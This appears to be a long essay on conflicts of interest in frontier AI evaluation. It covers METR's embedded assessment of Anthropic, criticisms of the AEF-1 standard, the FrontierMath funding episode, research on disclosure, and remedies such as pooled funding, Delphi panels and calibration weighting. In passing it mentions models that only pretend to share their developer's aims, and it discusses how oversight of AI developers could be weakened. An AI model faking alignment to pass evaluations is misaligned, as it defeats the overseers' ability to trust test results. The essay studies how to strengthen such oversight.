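| Companies redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Companies cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings | METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access |
| Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees | Access was broad, but Anthropic could refuse requests |

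### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has mapped the forum's links to the AI industry, thinks that AEF-1 makes evaluations look more independent than they are. His main objection, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), is that the standard ignores what other fields have learned about conflicts of interest. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and cites 39 works, nearly all of them about AI, while the conflict policy of the main committee of medical journal editors is about one page long.

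**Employment.** The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- METR answered "No" to this question for its Anthropic assessment, although one evaluator had been in talks about a job there.
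- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a report by Transluce that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his former job.

In the first example, METR did disclose the job talks elsewhere in its report. Its own rules covered a conflict that the standard's question missed, so someone who read only the checklist would not know about it.

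**Competitors.** AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Under American heart associations' rules for medical guidelines, a panelist with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the arrangement. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

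The standard mentions shares held by a spouse or dependant, but Bak-Coleman thinks it is too lenient about other relatives, friends and colleagues. He imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company, and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. The sister, who still works at the company, offers him a much better-paid job there during the evaluation. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

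**Future access.** The founder in the story also worries that a harsh report would mean no more invitations. AEF-1 can do little about this because it sets conditions for one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues describe the same pressure on researchers who depend on industry infrastructure, and point out that it can work without a company censoring anyone.

The story's evaluator gets its money from a charity whose founder has invested in the company. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, has advised OpenAI, worked at the charity Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the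 Forecasting Research Institute. He now runs Guidelight, one of the groups whose independence Bak-Coleman questions.

The employment objection is the strongest, because the wording has a plain gap that a time limit would close. The donor objection is harder to assess, because almost any two organisations in a small field will have some link. Bak-Coleman anticipates this reply and argues that the public's trust depends on the structure rather than on anyone's intentions. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assessed oil companies. That is a good argument for disclosure, even if the assessments are right.

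### Gyges on METR's independence

SE Gyges made a more specific criticism in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges starts with these ties, arguing that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

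The next objection is that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR could not even keep a record of what the company does. This is convincing if the aim is supervision. Size matters less for a single question, such as how quickly test scores are rising, which a few people can investigate with the right data.

Gyges also disputes that METR is financially independent. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are those companies' main product and could be worth millions of dollars. Adan and colleagues would partly agree. In their framework, credits from a provider give an evaluator only partial control over its resources, because the provider can withdraw them. A charity's grant, by contrast, counts as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts.

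The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to Gyges, METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient but recently received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

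Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their report. This is the hardest of Gyges's points to answer, because it would apply even if METR's staff had no friends at Anthropic and paid for their own tokens. The November assessment, published seven weeks later, showed that METR was willing to disagree with the company, but it did not give METR any power to make the company act.

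### Replies to the critics

METR's written conflict policy requires staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person involved contributed to the assessment. Staff then ask whether, if METR published all of it, "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the result. This test covers job talks and friendships as well as shares, so it avoids the narrow wording that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to judge what a reasonable person would think. Bak-Coleman quotes the test and thinks METR's wider network fails it.

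METR says it cannot accept donations even from employees of the leading AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. With so many funders, no single one should have much power over it. But the ban does not cover investors in those companies, whose wealth may depend on the same share price as the employees' wealth.

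Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators should be experts in assessing the most advanced models and know how such tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They should also hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Full independence is difficult to achieve while evaluators rely on Anthropic for access.

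The two criteria also conflict. People often learn how advanced models behave by working at a company that builds them, as Cunningham did at OpenAI. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, and only some of them could have done the work at Anthropic. If half of a pool of 12 qualified people had worked for, advised or applied to a leading developer in the past four years, excluding them would leave six, perhaps too few to assess several companies at once. Requiring only disclosure of those ties, as *PNAS* does, would exclude nobody.

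Scarcity is a weaker excuse for other ties. It may explain why METR needs people who used to work at OpenAI, but not why an evaluator should negotiate for a job with a company while assessing it, or why a company should be able to veto a report. METR said in its review of the February risk report that it aims to end such vetoes and limit companies to redactions.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

A company can have a tie to a test without choosing its participants. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. Epoch kept the problems private so that AI developers could not train their models on the answers. The following month, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2 percent.

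Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the project until the day of that announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted in January 2025 that it had been a mistake not to be more open with them, and said a contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and that Epoch was keeping a separate set OpenAI had not seen.

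The secrecy may have affected who wrote the test. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they were unaware of OpenAI's exclusive access, and that most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known. If such people had declined, FrontierMath would have had different problems, and o3's score might have been higher or lower.

Epoch later tested the public release of o3 and got a score of about 10 percent, well below OpenAI's 25 percent. The gap can't show whether OpenAI's access to the problems had raised its score, because the two tests differed in other ways. The public model was not the same as the one OpenAI had tested, the sets of problems were different, and OpenAI may have used more computing power per problem.

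### Whether ties changed any findings

Nobody has measured whether a tie changed the result in any of these cases. Anthropic's critics can point to a badly designed survey, and METR's critics to friendships, tokens and a job offer, but none of them has an assessment of the same evidence by people without the ties. METR's defenders can't supply one either. A team without such ties could repeat the work only if Anthropic let it see the redacted material, and the team would then depend on Anthropic for access too.

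Repeating a single assessment would show little, because two careful teams can disagree by chance. Researchers would need about 40 assessments by evaluators with ties to the company and about 40 by evaluators without them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the Gujarat pollution audits. They would also need a way to find out which assessments were wrong. METR published only about half a dozen reports on Anthropic in 2026.

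## Remedies and what each one costs

Organisers can rarely tell whether a panellist's ties have changed a verdict, so they have to choose remedies by how well each has worked elsewhere and by its drawbacks. No remedy addresses every problem. Barring company employees doesn't prevent anchoring, for example, and a secret ballot has no effect on who is invited.

| Remedy | Problem it mainly addresses | Main cost |
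| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Hidden stakes | Readers may not know how to use it, and members may feel freer to exaggerate |
| Exclusion, recusal and cooling-off periods | Known stakes | Lost expertise |
| Pooled payment and outside appointment | Dependence on the company under assessment | New institutions, and power for whoever appoints |
| Balanced membership | One-sided selection | Equal seats for views with unequal support |
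| Private estimates, blind grading and reported dissent | Anchoring and deference | Time, and less chance to question colleagues |
| Weighting by track record | Differences in skill | Needs questions with known answers |

### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt, and the UN panel relies on it heavily. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure helps people who receive advice. In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators written suggestions.

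Estimators guessed how much money was in jars that held $18.16 on average, and they always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when their estimator guessed too high. Some estimators with these conflicted advisers saw a note disclosing the conflict, in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. Cain gives the full results in a doctoral dissertation.

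| Average | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. The estimators discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more than when the conflict was hidden, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. Guesses that were too high cancelled out guesses that were too low, so the average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right, but individual errors were about 30 percent larger than without disclosure.

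There are two likely reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate, which the researchers call strategic exaggeration. Or they may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which they call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments in which the evidence for moral licensing was stronger. Some advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but a smaller group held back because they thought obvious exaggeration would backfire.

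The coin experiment was flawed because most people underestimated the value of the jars, so estimators who sensibly discounted inflated advice often moved away from the truth. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict. A later replication also found that advice was more biased with disclosure, but that disclosure had little or no effect on the people who received the advice.

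Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers gained if people chose the worse of two prize draws. When advisers recommended that draw, 52 percent of people followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81 percent did if the adviser had disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after disclosure, but they felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. The effect was much weaker when someone other than the adviser revealed the conflict secretly. This suggests that a panel's secretariat should circulate members' interests in writing, instead of having members announce them to colleagues who must then decide whether to disagree.

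Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, people can punish bad advice, or professional norms are strong. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell when an adviser was lying. In one of them, advisers knew a very narrow range for the true value, so later feedback exposed anyone who went outside it. Cain has a stake in this dispute, but the reply seems right about long-range AI forecasts, because nobody can catch a panelist lying about 2040 and most biased panelists probably believe what they say.

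The strongest argument for disclosure may be that it discourages people from taking on conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein found in three experiments that advisers who could avoid a conflict tended to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A professor on an AI panel might turn down a consulting fee for that reason, but an employee of an AI company can't avoid the conflict without resigning.

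### Telling reviewers about conflicts

People who review a panel's work might make better use of disclosures than students do. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, tested this at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Over almost four years, they sent the authors' disclosures to about half of each paper's reviewers. The trial covered 1,480 papers and 838 reviewers.

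Reviewers who saw the disclosures gave an average score of 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the others gave 2.70. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85 respectively, so disclosure didn't make reviewers noticeably harsher. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 0.4 points, the smallest that the journal's editors had said would typically change their decision. Most of the reviewers remembered seeing the disclosures, and they generally believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it.

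Many of the declared conflicts were mild, since only 22 percent of the conflicted papers reported commercial funding and others had grants from governments, nonprofits or universities. But scores for the commercially funded papers hardly differed either (2.88 with disclosure and 2.85 without), and the margin of error makes a drop of 0.4 points unlikely. Reviewers also didn't know who wrote the papers, so the results might be different for a panel whose members are well known.

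John and colleagues suggested that reviewers may have ignored the disclosures because nobody had told them how to respond, for example by recommending rejection, checking the methods more closely or consulting another expert.

RAND tried to answer that question for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from theft and attack. Three of the people who wrote it work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments to AI developers. They disclosed that several recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and that its staff had helped design the interviews and workshop behind the report. Participants ranked one of the recommendations, writing specifications for top-tier security red-teaming, second for cost-effectiveness.

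RAND gave its reviewers the full disclosure statement and asked them whether the methods had features that could favour the conflicted authors, and whether the recommendations were in proportion to the evidence. The statement justifies this by citing research as evidence that telling reviewers about conflicts "sharpens their scrutiny". John and colleagues found no such effect. But RAND's version may well work better, because its specific questions give reviewers guidance that the journal's reviewers lacked. RAND could easily test this by sending the questions to only half of its reviewers.

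The statement also shows that disclosure depends heavily on what authors think is worth reporting. It covers four of the 12 authors, the fourth of whom co-founded a start-up that monitors AI agents. It doesn't mention that another author works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells cybersecurity products.

### How much trust a conflict costs

In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they would trust various research findings, then revealed that an author had a conflict of interest. The disclosure lowered trust in an economics paper by 30 percent on average. Even leading economists trusted such papers 25 percent less.

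| What respondents learned | Fall in trust |
| --- | --- |
| A company kept the right to review results based on its data | 52% |
| The author earned $1 million as a consultant | 44% |
| The author is seeking a job with an organisation that benefits | 42% |
| The author earned $10,000 as a consultant | 37% |
| The author got such a job two years after publication | 30% |
| The result fits the author's political views | 17% |

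Paying an author 100 times as much lowered trust only a little further, which fits the view that people worry more about sincere bias than about bribery. A company's right to review the results lowered trust more than either fee did. If people feel the same way about AI evaluations, Anthropic's power to redact METR's reports may lower trust in them more than METR's refusal to take cash from Anthropic raises it.

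Barrios and colleagues argue that the 30 percent figure understates how much less a conflicted paper is worth, because readers already suspect that many papers have conflicts. A simplified version of their reasoning goes like this. Call the value of an unconflicted paper 1 and the value of a conflicted paper *c*. In the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, 59 percent of recent papers had some form of conflict. A reader who doesn't know whether a paper has one should therefore value it at

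0.41 + 0.59 × *c*

If learning of a conflict cuts this value by 30 percent, then *c* = 0.7 × (0.41 + 0.59 × *c*), which gives *c* ≈ 0.49. A conflicted paper would be worth slightly less than half as much as an unconflicted one.

These results measure what people believe, not how biased the papers are. Economists were also more lenient about conflicts in their own specialism than in others, which is a reason not to let AI researchers alone decide which of their ties matter. A standard discount would also be unfair to careful work, because a reader needs to discount a result less when the method leaves less room for judgment. Barrios and colleagues combined reviews of medical research and found that the odds of a statistically significant result were 22.4 times as high with industry funding as without it in observational studies, but only 1.3 times as high in randomised trials.

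Disclosure can also make readers trust honest experts less. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, describe a "disclosure penalty" for advisers who reveal a conflict, even when their advice was good. A panel that publishes long lists of trivial ties may put off good candidates without helping readers find the ties that matter.

### Exclusion, recusal and cooling-off periods

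Organisers can keep conflicted people off a panel, or let them join but limit what they do. *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society* limits voting. Members may not vote on recommendations if they have a financial tie to the maker of a relevant product or to its competitor, or if they wrote a paper that served as evidence for the guidelines. The authorship rule covers intellectual conflicts, and organisers can apply it by checking public author lists instead of judging people's convictions.

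Barring members with a conflict of interest from voting does more harm when few other people know the subject. If three members of a 12-person AI panel understand a certain kind of hacking test because they designed it, the panel would lose its three best-informed votes. If the three could still speak, their colleagues would hear what they know but might defer to them. The panel could reduce this problem by questioning the three as witnesses and then discussing the evidence without them. The witnesses wouldn't be there to correct misunderstandings, so they should be able to comment on the draft.

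Some organisers make exceptions to their conflict-of-interest rules for experts they can't easily replace. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes how the FDA, under its rules at the time, could let a conflicted expert join an advisory committee if the need for that person's expertise outweighed the conflict. These waivers keep expertise on the panel, but if organisers always grant them, the rule excludes no one.

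In AI, a strict rule could exclude many people. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing. At least one author worked for a company in 27.65 percent of the papers overall and in more than a third of those from 2024. The share was 35 percent at EMNLP, a top conference, and 18 percent at workshops, so a strict rule would probably exclude a larger share of leading researchers than of others.

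These figures count papers, not people. Only 2.68 percent of the papers were written entirely by industry authors, so about nine in ten of the papers with a company author were collaborations with people outside industry. A rule against current company employees would therefore exclude far fewer people than one that also covered their co-authors. Among papers with at least one author from outside industry, about 26 percent also had a company author. If these collaborations were random, about 77 percent of academics with five papers would have written at least one with someone from a company. The true share is probably lower because the same people tend to collaborate repeatedly, but a rule covering co-authors could still exclude a large part of the field.

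Exclusion also changes which views remain on a panel. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* argues that barring everyone who has worked with the food industry would fill committees with epidemiologists and biomedical scientists and leave out people with practical knowledge of food. The paper does not measure this effect, but Li's study of grant review found that closeness to a subject brings both bias and knowledge. The people who remain may also have conflicts of interest. Kanter and Mankowitz cite estimates that 68 percent of patient advocacy groups receive donations from drug, device or biotechnology companies. If an AI panel were made up of nonprofit staff, their employers could similarly depend on donors who own shares in AI companies.

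Cooling-off periods are a compromise, since they exclude people only for a time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends them both for people who leave AI companies to become auditors and for auditors who want to join AI companies. A wait after an audit makes auditors less tempted to go easy on a company they may want to join. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, a two-year gap reduced the loss of trust but didn't remove it.

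When people move from companies to panels, a long waiting period lets their knowledge go out of date. Leading AI developers release a new model about every two months, according to a timeline that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so someone who waited two years would miss about a dozen releases from their old employer. A shorter ban that covered only assessments of that employer would preserve more of this knowledge, but the person might then have a reason to be harsh on the employer's rivals.

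### Changing who pays and who appoints

A company that chooses its own evaluator can try several and publish only the best result. Suppose that each of four evaluators has an independent 20 percent chance of passing a system that deserves to fail. A company that can try all four has a 59 percent chance of getting a pass, compared with 20 percent if someone else assigns one of the four. Kalkar and colleagues point out that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take a package of securities to another rating agency if the first wouldn't give it the top rating.

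Kalkar and colleagues propose to prevent this with a compulsory pooled fund for "independent verification organizations", which would check AI systems against set criteria:

- AI companies would pay fees into the fund, with larger or more complex assessments costing more.
- An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would assign the work and pay for it.
- Companies could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a different one.
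- Evaluators would receive payment as they completed stages of the work. A favourable result would earn them nothing extra, and neither would finding more failures.
- Part of the money would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

They would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, much as US law restricts what financial auditors can sell. The arrangement resembles the reform that cut false pollution reports in Gujarat, except that the administrator would assign evaluators by rotation or competitive selection instead of at random. Competitive selection would help match skills to tasks but give evaluators a reason to please the administrator. Drawing at random from a list of qualified teams would avoid that problem if the list was long enough.

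The list of qualified teams would be short at present. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with AI companies' staff, and they repeat a warning that similar training and social circles could produce an ideological "monoculture". If six teams are qualified and four have a conflict with a particular company, the administrator has only two to choose from. Changing who pays also can't remove a belief that all six teams share.

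Funding a panel through a separate body doesn't always end its dependence on the company either. Meta set up a trust with an initial $130 million to fund the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts. Meta has no direct say over the board's contracts, but the board still relies on it to add money to the trust. Funding would be much harder for a company to withdraw if the law required it, as it does with the fees that public companies pay for the oversight of their auditors.

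Several American states have started to build parts of such a system. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the new laws:

| State | What the law does |
| --- | --- |
| California (SB 813) | Lets organisations earn official designation as verifiers, but doesn't require AI companies to use them |
| California (AB 1405) | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut (HB 5222) | Starts a pilot with up to five verifiers |
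| Illinois (SB 315) | Requires annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |

A public register makes it easier to see who does audits and to remove bad auditors, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor listed. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent this, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Like the open letter on embedded evaluators, these proposals come partly from people who could end up doing the work. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Kalkar and her colleagues belong to evaluation organisations.

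The biggest drawback of these reforms is that they need many institutions, most of which don't exist yet. They would also give a lot of power to whoever appoints the evaluators. Governments can abuse that power just as companies can, and when Kennedy replaced the entire US vaccine committee, he showed how quickly one official can change a panel. Fixed terms and published selection rules would make such abuse harder but not impossible. A pooled fund also can't provide access to unreleased models. Unless the law required cooperation, a company might show less to an evaluator it hadn't chosen.

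### Balanced panels

If organisers can't find enough people without stakes, they can appoint people whose stakes bias them in opposite directions. This is most useful for intellectual conflicts, which are hard to exclude. Opposite biases can almost cancel out, as they did in Moore and colleagues' experiments, but only if they are about the same size. If company staff estimate a risk 5 points too low and critics estimate it 15 points too high, the average estimate of a panel with equal numbers of each will be 5 points too high.

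The most serious objection to balance is that it treats the camps as equally well supported. Suppose 90 of 100 qualified experts put some risk at 2 percent and the other ten put it at 30 percent. The average of all 100 is 4.8 percent. A panel split equally between the camps would average 16 percent, and a reader could easily conclude that the field is evenly split. Reweighting could correct the average if organisers knew the true shares. The majority may still be wrong, so the size of each camp doesn't show which has the better evidence.

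For this reason, a balanced panel is better at finding weak arguments than at producing a single number. It could report each camp's estimate separately, with the evidence that would change that camp's mind. The collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters did roughly this, and its account of why they disagreed is more useful than the average of their 22 estimates.

Organisers also have to decide which disagreements to balance. A panel could have equal numbers of optimists and pessimists about AI progress, of people focused on present harms and on future catastrophes, and of people from rich and poor countries. Those three divisions give eight combinations, so a panel of 40 would have only five people in each. Someone appointed to represent a camp may feel obliged to defend it even after hearing a good argument against it.

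One or two dissenters may be enough to prevent groupthink. Stucke and Bentley, replying to Barrios and colleagues, point to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Many went along with the group, but when one person broke with the majority, conformity fell by as much as 85 percent. A lone dissenter will probably have less influence on questions of AI risk, where the correct answer isn't obvious.

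Stucke and Bentley also argue that readers can't discount a bias once later work has absorbed it. More than 400 US court decisions cited the "consumer welfare" standard in competition law, but only 16 of them cited the disputed book it came from. An estimate of AI progress could spread the same way from a company to academic papers and then to a panel whose members have no ties to the company. Adding someone to the panel who knows where the estimate came from might help more than checking the members' shareholdings.

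### Private estimates, blind grading and reported dissent

Changes in procedure are fairly cheap, and they address anchoring and deference without removing anyone. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. A panel that estimates the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack could use it as follows:

1. Each member writes down an estimate, a range and reasons before seeing anyone else's.
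2. A facilitator circulates the estimates and reasons without names.
3. Members question the reasons, ideally in writing so that nobody can dominate.
4. Each member privately gives a final estimate.
5. The panel publishes both rounds, so readers can see how far the discussion moved people.

Keeping the first round private preserves independent information that would be lost if members deferred to one another. The experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe also support private final answers, since people were less likely to follow a conflicted adviser's bad advice when they decided in private or had time to think. But with anonymous answers, members can't tell whether an unusual estimate comes from the one colleague who has tested the system, and nobody has to defend a careless answer in person. The facilitator could address the first problem by listing relevant experience next to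 each estimate, although in a small field this might reveal who wrote it.

Adding rounds to reduce deference may create a composition effect instead, because members can drop out of a long procedure. Half of the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament dropped out over several months. Private answers also don't protect against an anchor that everyone saw beforehand. To avoid a shared anchor, organisers need to give members different starting numbers, or none.

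Blind grading hides who produced the work. A company that wants to compare its chatbot with rivals could mix their answers, remove the names and have graders score each answer separately. This prevents loyalty from affecting the scores unless graders recognise a chatbot's style. Blinding is far from universal even in medicine, where 46 percent of the top 50 journals routinely let reviewers see authors' names in 2019, according to John and colleagues. It is also impossible for some AI assessments, such as the one METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic conducting, because the assessor has to know which company it is working in.

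Reporting dissent takes little effort and is very informative. If the EU's scientific panel voted 31 to 29 to send an alert, replacing one member could have produced a tie. A vote of 58 to 2 would be much more robust, but readers couldn't tell the two apart if the panel published only its decision. The panel could also publish the minority's reasons, which would help outsiders judge whether the members disagreed about facts or about how much risk is acceptable.

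The main risk of publishing dissents is that companies or governments will use any disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. Naming the dissenters might also discourage members from disagreeing with an employer or a government that nominated them. Publishing vote counts and unsigned reasons avoids most of these problems, but then readers can't check whether all the dissenters worked for AI companies. A panel could solve this by reporting the votes of members with and without declared conflicts separately, if each group is large enough to keep individual votes anonymous.

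### Weighting members by track record

Besides trying to protect panel members' judgment from outside influence, organisers can measure how good each member's judgment is and give more weight to the best. Roger Cooke, a risk analyst, set out a method for doing this in 1991, now called the classical model. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, class it among the tests that compare people's confidence with how often they are right.

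The organisers first ask each expert calibration questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For an AI panel, these might include how many of 200 programming tasks a new model solved. For each question, the expert gives three numbers that, in the expert's judgement, the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below, respectively. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's confidence is well judged, 5 percent of true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45 percent in each of the middle two and 5 percent in the highest.

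The organisers then measure how far the expert's actual results differ from those percentages:

*D* = sum over the four intervals of *s* × ln(*s* / *p*)

Here *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval, *p* is the share that should have, and an interval with no true values adds zero. With *N* questions, the organisers compare 2 × *N* × *D* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives the calibration score, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

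The following example uses three invented experts and ten questions. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true values in the four intervals.

| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Calibration × information | Final weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 64% |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.6 | 0.003 | 0% |
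| Chloe | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 36% |

For Ana, *D* is about 0.044, so 2 × *N* × *D* is 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. The information score, whose values are made up for this example, measures how narrow an expert's ranges are relative to the full range of plausible answers. It prevents experts from getting a high weight by giving ranges so wide that they nearly always contain the true value. Ben gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, when only one should have.

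The organisers multiply each expert's two scores and give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff, here 0.05. They scale the remaining products to add up to 100 percent and use them as weights to average the experts' answers to the question they care about. If Ana gives some AI milestone a 20 percent chance, Ben 90 percent and Chloe 50 percent, the ordinary average is 53 percent. The weighted average is 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50, or about 31 percent.

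Ten questions are too few to judge anyone reliably. An expert whose 90 percent ranges are perfectly calibrated has about a 7 percent chance of missing three or more out of ten. An overconfident expert, whose ranges contain the truth only 70 percent of the time, has a 38 percent chance of missing two or fewer. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that organisers with enough resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2 percent. Few AI specialists would have time to answer that many questions.

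It may still be worth trying on a smaller scale, because the obvious alternative, choosing panel members by their CVs, relies on weak evidence of skill, at least for forecasting. Atanasov and Himmelstein ranked five kinds of evidence about forecasting skill by how closely they relate to accuracy. Past accuracy came first, and signs of expertise, such as qualifications, publications and people's confidence in their own knowledge, came last.

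Track records help least with the most important questions. A forecast about human extinction by 2100 will resolve too late to affect how panelists are weighted, and in the persuasion tournament, short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to forecasters' long-term estimates of risk. The choice of calibration questions could also decide who gets the most weight. In that tournament, a test about AI benchmarks would have favoured the experts, who were more worried, while a test about hydrogen prices would have favoured the superforecasters.

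Atanasov and Himmelstein describe scoring people before the answers are known by how close their forecasts are to the average forecast of their peers. This score is more closely related to accuracy than any other kind of evidence except past accuracy. But it works only if the group is roughly right, and it would give little weight to someone who correctly spotted a danger that everyone else missed.

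Weighting also reduces the effective size of a panel. In the example, Ben's view no longer counts and Ana's makes up nearly two thirds of the result, so the other panelists would do little to offset an error in her judgment. A cautious organiser would report the weighted and unweighted results together.

Evaluators who look for faults in existing systems are easier to test. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic science, in which laboratories slip test cases with known answers into examiners' routine work without telling them. An organiser could plant 20 faults in a model and count how many each team finds. This would compare the skill of teams with and without ties to a developer on the same model, but a team able to find faults could still choose not to report them when its own funding was at stake.
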